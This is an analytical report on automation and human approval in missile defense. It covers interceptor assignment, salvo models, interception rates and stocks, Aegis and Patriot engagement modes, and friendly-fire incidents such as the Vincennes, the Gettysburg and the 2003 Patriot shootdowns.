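According to *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025), fire control needs to assign interceptors to missiles within a few seconds, so it has to settle for a good assignment rather than search for the best one. The simplest approach is a greedy algorithm, which finds the pairing that reduces expected damage most, fixes it, and repeats until the interceptors run out. When all the interceptors are alike, this gives the best possible assignment, because each extra shot at a missile reduces expected damage less than the one before.

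The greedy program can choose badly when the interceptors differ. Suppose two missiles would do equal damage. Interceptor A would destroy missile 1 with probability 0.9 and missile 2 with probability 0.8. Interceptor B has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. The greedy program sends A to missile 1, leaving B for missile 2, and on average one missile gets through. Sending A to missile 2 and B to missile 1 would cut the average to 0.4. Many programs start with a greedy plan and test swaps like this one, keeping any that help, until time runs out. Others, including the 2025 method, keep many plans and improve them in parallel on graphics chips.

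Engineers have worked on this assignment problem for decades. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) adapts the greedy idea to several units that exchange little data. It cites a 1990 set of assignment algorithms for the midcourse battle manager of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that the United States planned in the 1980s. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) proposes using a large language model for the dynamic version of the problem, in which the defender assigns interceptors in stages as results come in. Both papers are research proposals. A language model seems an odd choice for a calculation that simpler programs already do quickly.

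No officer could solve a problem like this by hand during a raid, so software computes a plan and the officer approves it. If she approves it one shot at a time, some of the plan will be out of date before she finishes, because the missiles have moved and some of the interceptors in the plan can no longer arrive in time.

People still have a say through the numbers in the formula. They have to decide beforehand whether a missile heading for a radar matters more than one heading for a fuel depot, and how many interceptors to save for the next raid. Both *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models* and the 2025 paper treat the interceptors used as a second objective alongside the missiles that survive. Software can list the best available trade-offs between the two, but it can't determine how many missiles a commander should let through today to have interceptors tomorrow.

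### Hughes's salvo equations

Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, worked on a simpler question: how many ships does a fleet lose when another fleet fires at it all at once? His model, which Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, offered for exploratory analysis, subtracts the missiles that the defenders can stop from the missiles that would otherwise hit, and divides the remainder by the number of hits that put a ship out of action:

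Blue ships lost = (αA − zB) / x

Here A is the number of Red ships and α the number of accurate missiles each one fires. B is the number of Blue ships, z the number of missiles each can stop, and x the number of hits each can take. A second equation with the roles reversed gives Red's losses. Neither side's losses can be less than zero or more than its whole fleet. According to *Distributed Maritime Operations*, an analysis from the maritime-security organization CIMSEC, the defense includes jamming and decoys as well as missiles.

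Suppose three Blue ships can each stop 12 missiles, and each is lost after two hits. If Red fires 36 missiles, Blue stops them all. If Red fires 40, four get through and Blue loses two ships. If Red fires 42, only six more than Blue can stop, Blue loses all three.

Slow decisions reduce z, the number of missiles each ship can intercept. If approval delays make each Blue ship intercept two fewer missiles, the fleet stops 30 missiles instead of 36, and a 36-missile salvo that would have done no damage destroys all three ships. The same delay makes no difference against a salvo of 20, because the fleet can still stop them all. A commander could reasonably keep a person approving each shot against small attacks and switch to supervised automatic fire when the number of tracks approaches what the crew can handle, as long as the crew can switch quickly enough.

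The sharp threshold comes partly from Hughes's equation, in which no missiles get through until the defense reaches capacity. In the leak formula, some get through even in a small salvo because interceptors sometimes miss. Real defenses combine both patterns, letting a few missiles through at first and then rapidly more once they run out of time, guidance or interceptors. Wills (2022) still describes Hughes's equations as a standard way of understanding cruise missile combat.

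### Raids on Israel

Official interception rates often combine drones with missiles, which makes them hard to interpret. The Israeli military said that in April 2024 Iran launched about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles, and that Israel and its allies stopped 99 percent of them. A slow drone counts as much as a ballistic missile in that figure, and some of the ballistic missiles got through.

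Iran's attack of October 2024 consisted of about 180 ballistic missiles by the Israeli count, and the United States fired 12 SM-3 interceptors at them, according to CSIS. In the June 2025 war, Iran launched about 550 ballistic missiles over 12 days, and US forces fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s, according to news reports cited by CSIS. Israel also fired its own interceptors. The lowest estimates put THAAD use nearer 100. Using the higher THAAD figure, the United States alone fired about four interceptors for every ten Iranian missiles.

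In 2026 Iran fired at Israel again, and at US forces and their partners across the Middle East. Park of CSIS writes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that interception rates were "high—though not perfect" and that the attacks that got through caused casualties and extensive damage to bases.

The strain on a crew depends on how many missiles arrive in the same minute or two, and the total for a whole war is a poor measure of that. If 550 missiles were spread evenly over 12 days, about 46 would arrive each day, which a few operators could handle.

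### Raids on Ukraine

Ukraine's figures distinguish more clearly between types of weapon. Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) lists 4,657 intercepted Shahed attack drones, 1,935 of them jet-powered, and only 64 cruise, ballistic and other missiles. It also lists 86 Banderols, small weapons that Ukrainian reports sometimes count with the drones. Eight of the 64 missiles were Iskander-M or KN-23 ballistic missiles, and eight were Zircons, which Russia describes as hypersonic. The ministry gives no launch totals, so interception rates can't be calculated from these figures.

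The overall interception rate must therefore describe mostly drones. Kossov (2026), *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, reports that it rose from 80.2 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March 2026. Rates for single raids in the autumn were lower. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian Air Force destroys or neutralizes three missiles and 96 enemy UAVs* reports that 96 of 113 drones, or 85 percent, were stopped on the night of October 30. For the largest of these raids, on November 16 and 17, Interfax-Ukraine's *Over 200 enemy drones, three missiles, three Banderol (Dan-T) UAVs shot down* reports that the Air Force claimed 208 of 306, or 68 percent, with 60 more still to verify. These claims include drones that electronic jamming brought down, and the launch totals include decoys.

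Jet-powered drones are harder to stop, but how much harder is disputed. The law firm Steptoe estimates that about 50 percent are intercepted (*Ukraine’s Air Defense Disadvantage*, 2026). The Air Force claimed to have intercepted 71 of 83 on October 30 and, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Air defense downs 87 of 113 Russian drones*, 52 of 76 on November 26, or 68 percent. The ministry says the drones fly at around 400 kilometers per hour, so one detected 10 kilometers away arrives in about 90 seconds.

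Ukraine spreads the work of stopping hundreds of drones over aircraft, missile units, jamming crews and mobile gun teams. Many people make decisions at the same time, each about a few targets, so the drones do not overload one console. But few systems besides Patriot can stop ballistic missiles, so a small number of crews must make all the decisions about them.

Ukraine's defense against ballistic missiles is probably limited by its supply of interceptors rather than by human speed. Steptoe says that Ukraine intercepted only about 15 percent of them in July 2026, though the Air Force reported stopping five of eight on one night that month, according to Радіо Свобода's *Повітряні сили ЗСУ підтвердили знешкодження 5 з 8 балістичних ракет*. Steptoe also puts Russian ballistic missile attacks at up to 350 a month, and quotes President Zelenskyy as saying that Ukraine receives about 12 Patriot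 interceptors a month. At two per target, 12 interceptors can engage six missiles, so automating firing approval would make almost no difference to the remaining missiles, which could number up to 344 a month.

### Interceptor stocks in late 2026

The United States has far more interceptors than Ukraine, but it has used them much faster than it can replace them. CSIS estimated that it had 2,330 PAC-3 interceptors before the 2026 war with Iran. Rzeczpospolita's *USA mają problem* reports that, by CSIS's November 10 count, US forces had used between 1,596 and 1,697 of them. That would leave roughly 630 to 730, not counting new deliveries and about 400 older PAC-2 interceptors.

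Officials who spoke to the New York Times gave a higher estimate of the remaining stock. El Balad's *نيويورك تايمز* reports their figures as more than 1,500 Patriot interceptors used and fewer than 1,700 left. Counting PAC-2s would explain part of the difference from the CSIS estimate, but not all of it. CSIS works from budget documents and public information, while the officials have access to the real numbers but also have reasons to reassure. The true stock is probably between the two estimates.

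Estimates of the remaining THAAD interceptors differ more. In July, Korte (2026) reported in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes that CSIS estimated 234 to 278 of 452 were left. In November, Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* cited CNN's report that US forces had used nearly 80 percent, which would leave about 90.

Replacing these interceptors will take years. Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) reports, citing CSIS, that the United States received just 172 Patriot interceptors in fiscal 2026. In its 2025 study, CSIS expected no new THAAD interceptors for US forces before April 2027. Gulf News reports plans to raise annual production from about 600 to 2,000 PAC-3s by 2030, and from 96 to 400 THAAD interceptors, though some of that output will go to foreign buyers.

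Shot doctrine matters more now than it did before the war. On CSIS's November count, the remaining PAC-3s would run out after about 320 to 370 missiles if defenders fired two at each, or after about 490 to 560 if they fired a second only when the first missed. Homeland Security News Wire's *America Cannot Destroy Iran’s Missiles. China’s Will Be a Far Greater Challenge* cites a Wall Street Journal report that US intelligence believes Iran still has 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles. CSIS warns that thin stocks may force the United States and its partners to take more risks with interceptions. One such risk is firing a single interceptor with no time for another. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of success, this lets through 30 missiles in every 100, compared with 9 when defenders fire two.

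## How much do warships already decide by themselves?

A US warship with the Aegis combat system can do everything from detecting a missile to firing at it without anyone approving the shot. Captains usually require a person's approval and reserve the automatic setting for attacks that are too large or too fast for the crew. A captain gave the order in the Navy's two best-known missile launches at the wrong aircraft, in 1988 and 2024.

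### From kamikazes to Aegis

Ships faced saturation attacks before they had guided missiles to defend themselves. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) traces automation in US air defense to the massed kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and, soon afterward, to the fear of atomic bombers.

In October 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-built missiles, and the Soviet navy went on to plan for mass missile attacks by bombers, submarines and ships on American carrier groups. Older US ships searched with rotating radars, which detected each target only once every few seconds. Aegis, which first went to sea in 1983, uses fixed panels that steer their beams electronically, so one radar can search the whole sky while it tracks many targets. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, describes Aegis as the Navy's first system capable of "a fully automatic reaction to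 intense air warfare". NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships, credits it with cutting the time between detection and engagement to seconds.

### The four engagement settings

A computer called Command and Decision controls the ship's radar and weapons. In *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, Scharre (2018) describes the computer's four engagement settings. He watched a crew demonstrate them against simulated targets at the Navy's Aegis school in Dahlgren, Virginia.

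| Setting | What the software does | What a person does | Time to fire in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target | Works out the shot step by step and fires | Well under a minute |
| Semi-Auto | Computes part of the firing solution | Decides and fires | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | Does more of the engagement | Must still act before anything launches | Not given |
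| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets preset conditions | Supervises and can stop it | A few heartbeats |

Despite its name, Auto SM keeps a human in the loop. Only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop.

In the earlier ship example, the time to decide was about 104 seconds for a hypersonic glider, 63 for a subsonic sea-skimming missile and 16 for a supersonic one. Manual mode is fast enough for the glider and probably for the subsonic missile. It is too slow for the supersonic one, and Semi-Auto may be too. On speed alone, the case for using Auto-Special is therefore stronger for supersonic sea-skimmers than for gliders. The demonstration times are also best cases, because the crew expected a single target and had nothing else to do.

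Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the school, told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two missiles. But the watch is only ten or twelve people, and he worried that they may also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats while cruise missiles approach from several directions. "You want the man in the loop as much as possible," he said, but a crew can get overwhelmed.

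### How a crew writes a doctrine statement

Aboard an Aegis ship, a doctrine statement is a rule that the computer carries out, rather than the general guidance that "doctrine" means in most military writing. If a track meets certain conditions, the system takes a certain action. The conditions can include the track's speed, altitude, range and bearing, and how the crew or the software has identified it.

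A rule might be to engage a track in Auto-Special if it is not identified as friendly, is below 300 meters, is approaching faster than 200 meters per second, is within 40 kilometers, and lies between bearings of 030 and 120 degrees. These numbers are invented for illustration.

An airliner climbing through 4,000 meters would be safe from this rule because it is too high. A friendly jet landing on a carrier might also be safe, since it slows to roughly 70 meters per second on its final approach. But if the captain also wants the rule to stop propeller-driven attack drones, which fly at around 50 meters per second, he has to lower the minimum speed. The landing jet then meets every condition unless the ship can identify it as friendly. Each condition that protects something harmless also gives an attacker a way to avoid the rule.

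Officers and senior enlisted sailors begin writing these rules months before a deployment, using intelligence about the missiles they expect to meet, and the captain approves them. The crew can combine settings, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which may give less warning. They also prepare packages of rules for a saturation attack, and can activate them in seconds with one button. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had only a few modes, and designers had written the rules behind those modes years earlier.

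Scharre concludes that Aegis captures the captain's intent, whereas Patriot in 2003 mostly replaced the crew's judgment. This distinction holds for the kinds of attack the captain anticipated, but Aegis also fires at anything unexpected that meets its firing conditions.

### Who switches it on, and how to stop a shot

Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless he delegates that power in written orders to the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's combat information center on his behalf. Galluch, who had 18 years of experience when he took command of a destroyer, said he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, provided it was tested and ready.

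The crew also has a physical safeguard, the Fire Inhibit Switch. Unless someone inserts a key and turns it to green, no voltage reaches the launchers and no missile can launch. When crews arrive in a region, they test new rules safely by activating them with the key at red and checking whether anything nearby would have triggered them. In the Auto-Special demonstration, the tactical action officer turned the key to green only after the target had appeared and back to red as soon as the missiles had launched, so firing still depended on a person even though the setting was nominally fully automatic.

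The crew can destroy its own missile in flight. When they did so in the simulator, the missile disappeared from the radar a few seconds after they pressed the button. An interceptor that averages 1.2 kilometers per second reaches a target 12 kilometers away in ten seconds, so someone has to notice a mistaken launch, report it and press the button within that time.

Scharre later argued in the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre* that a supervised ship is a poor precedent for weapons that search for targets on their own. He said the comparable case would be setting a ship to Auto-Special, pointing it at enemy territory and having everyone get off.

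Some naval officers think the usual settings are too cautious. In *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper, Navy commander Montgomery (2019) imagines a destroyer near a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea, with Aegis set to require permission to fire, which she calls standard peacetime practice. Supersonic missiles arrive less than five seconds after the alarm and destroy the ship. She blames the crew's slow reactions and argues that software could improve self-defense and respect for the law of war if crews can predict and trace what it does.

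A sea-skimming missile traveling at 0.9 kilometers per second takes about 35 seconds to reach a ship from a 31.5-kilometer horizon, so the alarm in Montgomery's scenario comes some 30 seconds after radar could first have detected the missiles. Auto-Special would save the ship if the radar had been tracking them all that time, but not if it had missed them. Montgomery also gives the best reason for the caution she criticizes, which is that China could mistake one accidental launch there for an attack.

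### The Phalanx gun

The Phalanx is a 20-millimeter rapid-fire gun with its own radars, meant to shoot down missiles that have got past a ship's other defenses. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists it with Aegis among weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions.

In automatic mode, the gun's search radar looks for objects approaching the ship at speeds within set limits. A second radar tracks the target, and the gun opens fire when the target comes within range. The radar also follows the bullets so the computer can correct the aim. The gun stops when the target breaks up or no longer threatens the ship. The gun does not check for a friendly identification signal.

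The gun is effective out to about 1.5 kilometers. A subsonic missile covers that distance in five seconds and a Mach 3 missile in less than two. An operator who needed ten seconds to approve a shot would have to start well before the missile came into range. Crews therefore make the main decision in advance, by choosing when to put the gun in automatic mode. They can still order it to hold fire if they see a mistake in time.

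Automatic mode has caused accidents. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx set to automatic when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of reflective material that decoy radar-guided missiles. The gun fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri with a few rounds. The error did little damage, partly because the gun has a short range, but the same mistake with a long-range missile could destroy an airliner.

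Carriers and amphibious ships without Aegis can also fire automatically, using the Ship Self-Defense System. According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a Navy training text, the system combines detections from several sensors into one track and recommends an engagement to the operators. In its automatic mode, it can fire weapons, jam the missile's radar and launch decoys without waiting for the operators.

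### USS Stark, 1987: the crew did not fire

On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The Stark was not an Aegis ship, but it had a Phalanx, which the crew had left on standby. The crew had known about the jet well before it fired, but the United States was not fighting Iraq, and they did not treat it as a threat until very late.

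Human judgment failed first, and the Navy's inquiry blamed the captain and his tactical action officer. The ship's sensors also gave no clear warning of the missiles, which a lookout saw seconds before the first one hit. A Phalanx in automatic mode could have fired without anyone recognizing the attack, so this is the strongest of the three cases for supervised automatic fire. But the gun might not have stopped the missiles. It was mounted above the stern and they came from ahead, so the crew would probably have had to turn the ship to give it a clear shot.

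### USS Vincennes, 1988: the data were right

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The airliner was flying a commercial route and sending a civilian identification signal, but it did not answer the crew's radio warnings. The captain ordered two missiles fired, and they killed all 290 people aboard.

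The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined the ship's recorded data, which showed the airliner climbing while sailors in the combat information center were reporting that it was descending toward the ship. The Aegis radar and computers had tracked it correctly, so the failure was one of human judgment. The displays made the mistake easier to make, because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude and he depended on what others read from smaller ones.

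The crew fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off, which is a long time in missile defense, but they spent those minutes confirming a mistake they had already made. Scharre thinks more automation might have helped, since a computer would not have been distracted by the gun battle, and a system following well-written doctrine should not have fired at an airliner on a commercial route with a civilian signal. He is probably right about a rule aimed at sea-skimming missiles. However, a captain worried about F-14s would have needed a rule that covered aircraft at an airliner's height, and the passengers' safety would then have depended on how the rule treated the civilian signal.

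### USS Gettysburg, 2024: the data were wrong too

Early on December 22, 2024, local time, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members ejected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

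Hours earlier, the carrier had launched strikes on Yemen, and the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of the country, answered with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected. Link 16, the data network that shares aircraft positions between ships and jets, was down for about three hours that evening. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the watch was changing shifts as the jets came back, and that a helicopter landing on the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage. A radar plane overhead also had problems, and the cruiser's Identification Friend or Foe equipment, which sends a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer, had malfunctioned.

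The jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown". Sailors believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and they mistook the tracks for anti-ship cruise missiles. The Aviationist also repeats a statement that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with its own account of the faulty equipment. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators who described several intermittent failures of the identification system, and reports that the sailors on duty were unaware it was not working.

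Both the equipment and human judgment failed here. A correct reply from the jets would have identified them, but without one they were only "unknown", not "hostile", and people treated the tracks as missiles. Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also criticized the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

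Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the finding that sailors across the carrier group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", so lack of time was not the main problem. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute of each other, so an order to save the second jet had to come much faster. Investigators also found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. The Navy has not disclosed which Aegis setting the ship was using.

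Switching to Auto-Special would not have repaired the identification equipment. Whether the system fired on the jets would have depended on the speed and altitude limits in its rules. The second jet lit its afterburners to outrun the missile, and as it sped up, it could have more closely matched a rule written for fast, low missiles.

The shootdown also makes part of Scharre's argument out of date. In 2018 he wrote that Aegis ships had gone nearly 30 years without another incident like the Vincennes, and credited constant practice, strict control of the weapons and an officer corps that feared a repeat. Gettysburg had little of that practice with the ships it was defending. It had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and the Navy had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days because it was short of a refueling ship. The cruiser was in charge of the group's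 air defense, yet it took no part in planning that night's strikes. This fits Scharre's explanation of why Aegis had been safe, but it also shows that cutting training can quickly undo that safety.

### Fighting in the Red Sea

The Gettysburg error came during the longest run of missile and drone attacks on US warships in decades. Houthi forces tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times between October 2023 and the shootdown, according to Air Force Times. No Houthi weapon is publicly known to have hit a Navy ship.

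Many of these attacks were small or spread out. In October 2023 the destroyer USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles over nine or ten hours, about one every half hour. A crew can manage that rate with a person approving each shot, though the work is exhausting. Anti-ship ballistic missiles left less time. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US naval forces in the Middle East, told CBS's 60 Minutes in February 2024 that a captain had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot one down.

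That is less time than Scharre's crew took to fire in manual mode, but the two figures probably measure different things. Cooper was describing the captain's decision, and by then the software may already have tracked the missile and computed the shot. If so, his figure supports automating the work around the decision more clearly than removing the captain. The Navy has not published which settings its ships used, so the low number of hits cannot be credited to either human approval or Auto-Special.

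The closest known call came on January 30, 2024, when the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile. CNN, citing US officials, reported that the missile had come within about a mile of the ship. At 0.3 kilometers per second, it was a little over five seconds away. That leaves almost no time for anyone to approve a shot, so the gun was probably in automatic mode, but officials did not say so. They also did not explain why the ship's longer-range defenses had not stopped the missile first.

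The fighting also exposed faults in the software that crews depend on. According to The War Zone, a Navy officer told reporters that more than 30 surface ships had taken part in sustained combat and that the Navy had found a number of Aegis software problems that put crews at risk. The fault in how Aegis worked with the identification system affected other ships besides Gettysburg, including some that were not cruisers.

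### What the Navy has changed since

The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. Officials said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown, was fixing the identification software across the fleet, and had started 15 training initiatives. It also created an Office of Warfighting Advantage to feed lessons from accidents into training. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, lists training, cohesion and the failure of people on the cruiser to challenge a bad decision as the contributing causes. None of the announced changes alters who may authorize a shot.

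A 2026 paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that more of the effort should come earlier, with the military required to certify systems before it awards contracts. It treats brittle software as a design problem rather than an operator problem, and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The identification fault supports this, because even the most skilled operators could not have repaired it. But certification before purchase would not have given Gettysburg more days at sea with its carrier, and an Aegis captain can rewrite the rules long after the Navy has bought the system.

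The Navy and the Missile Defense Agency have concentrated on sensors, software and interceptors to defend against hypersonic weapons. *Accelerating Solutions to Defend Against Hypersonic Threats*, a 2024 student paper from the University of Southern California, quotes the agency's then director, Admiral Jon Hill, as saying that Aegis Sea-Based Terminal was the only active defense available against them. Sea-Based Terminal is meant to stop missiles in their final dive, and Hill expected its next upgrade in 2025.

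In March 2025, the destroyer USS Pinckney used that upgrade off Hawaii to detect and track a maneuvering hypersonic target and simulate firing an SM-6 at it. No interceptor flew, so the test did not show whether an SM-6 can turn hard enough to hit such a target. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, reported that a destroyer used Baseline 10, a newer version of the Aegis software, in a live-fire test of combined ballistic missile and air defense in March 2024. It also reported that the Navy expected the operational assessment of Baseline 10 to run through fiscal 2028.

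## How much do land-based theater defenses already decide by themselves?

A Patriot battery can do on land much of what an Aegis ship does, including launching at a ballistic missile without anyone approving the shot. Its crew has less control over how that happens than an Aegis crew does, and gets its authority to engage from a headquarters that may be far away. Patriot also operates where many friendly aircraft are flying. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aviators.

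### Patriot's two modes

Patriot operators sit at consoles in a truck-mounted shelter called the engagement control station. Their screens show a symbol for each track, the software's label for it, and a list of targets ranked by urgency. In semi-automatic mode, nothing launches until an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the crew can destroy the interceptor in flight.

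Patriot's designers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a US defense of the early 1970s against long-range nuclear missiles, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Army air defenses for more than 35 years, learned this from a contractor's engineer. Once Safeguard's operators gave a go-ahead, the computer controlled the rest of the engagement at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where tracks are easier to mislabel.

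Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all or nothing. Unlike an Aegis crew, a Patriot crew has few ways to influence which targets the software engages once the mode is on. His early studies also found the logic "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous tracks unreliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

Ballistic missiles changed that. Suppose a battery begins tracking targets at 100 kilometers and intercepts them at 20 kilometers, and its interceptors average 1.2 kilometers per second. By the formula used earlier for the glider, the crew has about 300 seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft flying at 0.25 kilometers per second, but only about 37 seconds for a ballistic missile coming in at 1.5. The numbers are illustrative, but the gap explains why a battery might fire automatically at ballistic missiles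 and still require approval for aircraft. The approval requirement protects a friendly jet only if the software classifies it as an aircraft.

Any request for permission to fire must also fit within the 37 seconds. A battery reports to a battalion headquarters, which coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force headquarters above the battalion controls engagement authority. In 2003, a crew could at first fire in self-defense without asking permission.

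### How crews came to trust the software

Patriot crews first used the automatic mode in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley says there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns, and the Army became overconfident. It then used less experienced crews, trained them less, and taught them to trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of drills that operators passed by following the procedure correctly, so they had little practice questioning the system's labels.

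Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, a warrant officer who had worked on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This account comes from Hawley himself, but a Pentagon panel that independently examined the same war also criticized the training that taught crews to trust the software.

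The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at watching a screen when almost nothing goes wrong. When something does go wrong, they first have to work out what the software has been doing, which uses up some of the time they have to stop it.

### The Tornado

On March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq when a Patriot battery near the border detected it. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed they were under attack. They received no reply to their identification signal, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defense. They shot down the jet, killing both men aboard.

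Accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, a newsletter article that draws on the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, reports that the British ultimately blamed the Tornado's faulty identification equipment, while an unofficial account blamed Patriot for mistaking the jet for a missile. The two explanations are compatible, since the first explains why the jet did not reply when queried and the second explains why the crew saw it as a threat. The British board of inquiry listed several causes, including labeling criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, when the crew needed to recognize only the ones Iraq might have.

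The battery's communications suite was also still in transit, which left the crew without a full picture of the air traffic around it, according to a British finding cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Brookings suggests the automation was probably enough to cause the shootdown, but that other systems might have prevented it if they had worked. Requiring a person's approval might not have helped much by itself, because an officer who saw a missile label, no friendly reply and a track heading toward her would have had good reason to approve the shot.

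### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted someone to check each target before launch while the system stayed in automatic mode, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This resembled the key on an Aegis ship, and it was safe as long as everyone knew that returning a launcher to ready would let the software fire.

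On April 2, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired a PAC-3 interceptor. Its seeker searched for a missile, found a US Navy F/A-18, and steered the interceptor into it, killing the pilot.

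Nothing could launch until a person acted, so the system nominally had a human in the loop. But the tactical director either did not know that his order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for failing to stop the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

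US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the operators' mistakes. According to a 2004 Washington Post story reproduced by the AI Incident Database, its investigators concluded that operators at two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. If all three groups relied on Patriot tracks affected by the same interference, their agreement was weak confirmation, and checking with a different kind of sensor would have been worth more.

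### What the Defense Science Board found

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defense in the war a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and destroyed eight and probably the ninth. These missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight, but the result still shows that the automatic mode could do the job it was built for.

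The board found three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents:

- **Identification.** The friend-or-foe signals "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already exposed the problem, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- **Connections.** Patriot, Aegis ships and radar planes did not reliably share or match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- **Operating philosophy.** Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack. In this war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged.

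With so many flights and so few missiles, even a very reliable system could be dangerous. Suppose each of the 60 or so Patriot batteries had one chance to mislabel each of the 41,000 flights, or about 2.5 million chances in all. If the software made one such error per million chances, it would label two or three friendly aircraft as missiles. With only nine real missiles, about one in five of its targets would then be a friendly aircraft. With 900 real missiles and the same error rate, fewer than three in a thousand would be.

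The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and most batteries never saw most flights, but the result is close to what happened. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements. A commander should therefore judge automatic fire partly by what is in the sky, because the same setting can be reckless on a day with one missile and hundreds of friendly jets but sensible during a large raid with friendly aircraft out of the area.

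The board also counted a third incident, in which a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy one. Trench Art identifies his aircraft as an F-16.

### What changed afterwards

The Air Force's first remedy after the F/A-18 shootdown was to take away Patriot's engagement authority, even in self-defense, so batteries could fire only when Air Force controllers specifically approved. Hawley points out that getting approval is often impractical against a ballistic missile because there is too little time. No more Iraqi missiles came, so it is unknown how many would have got through. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

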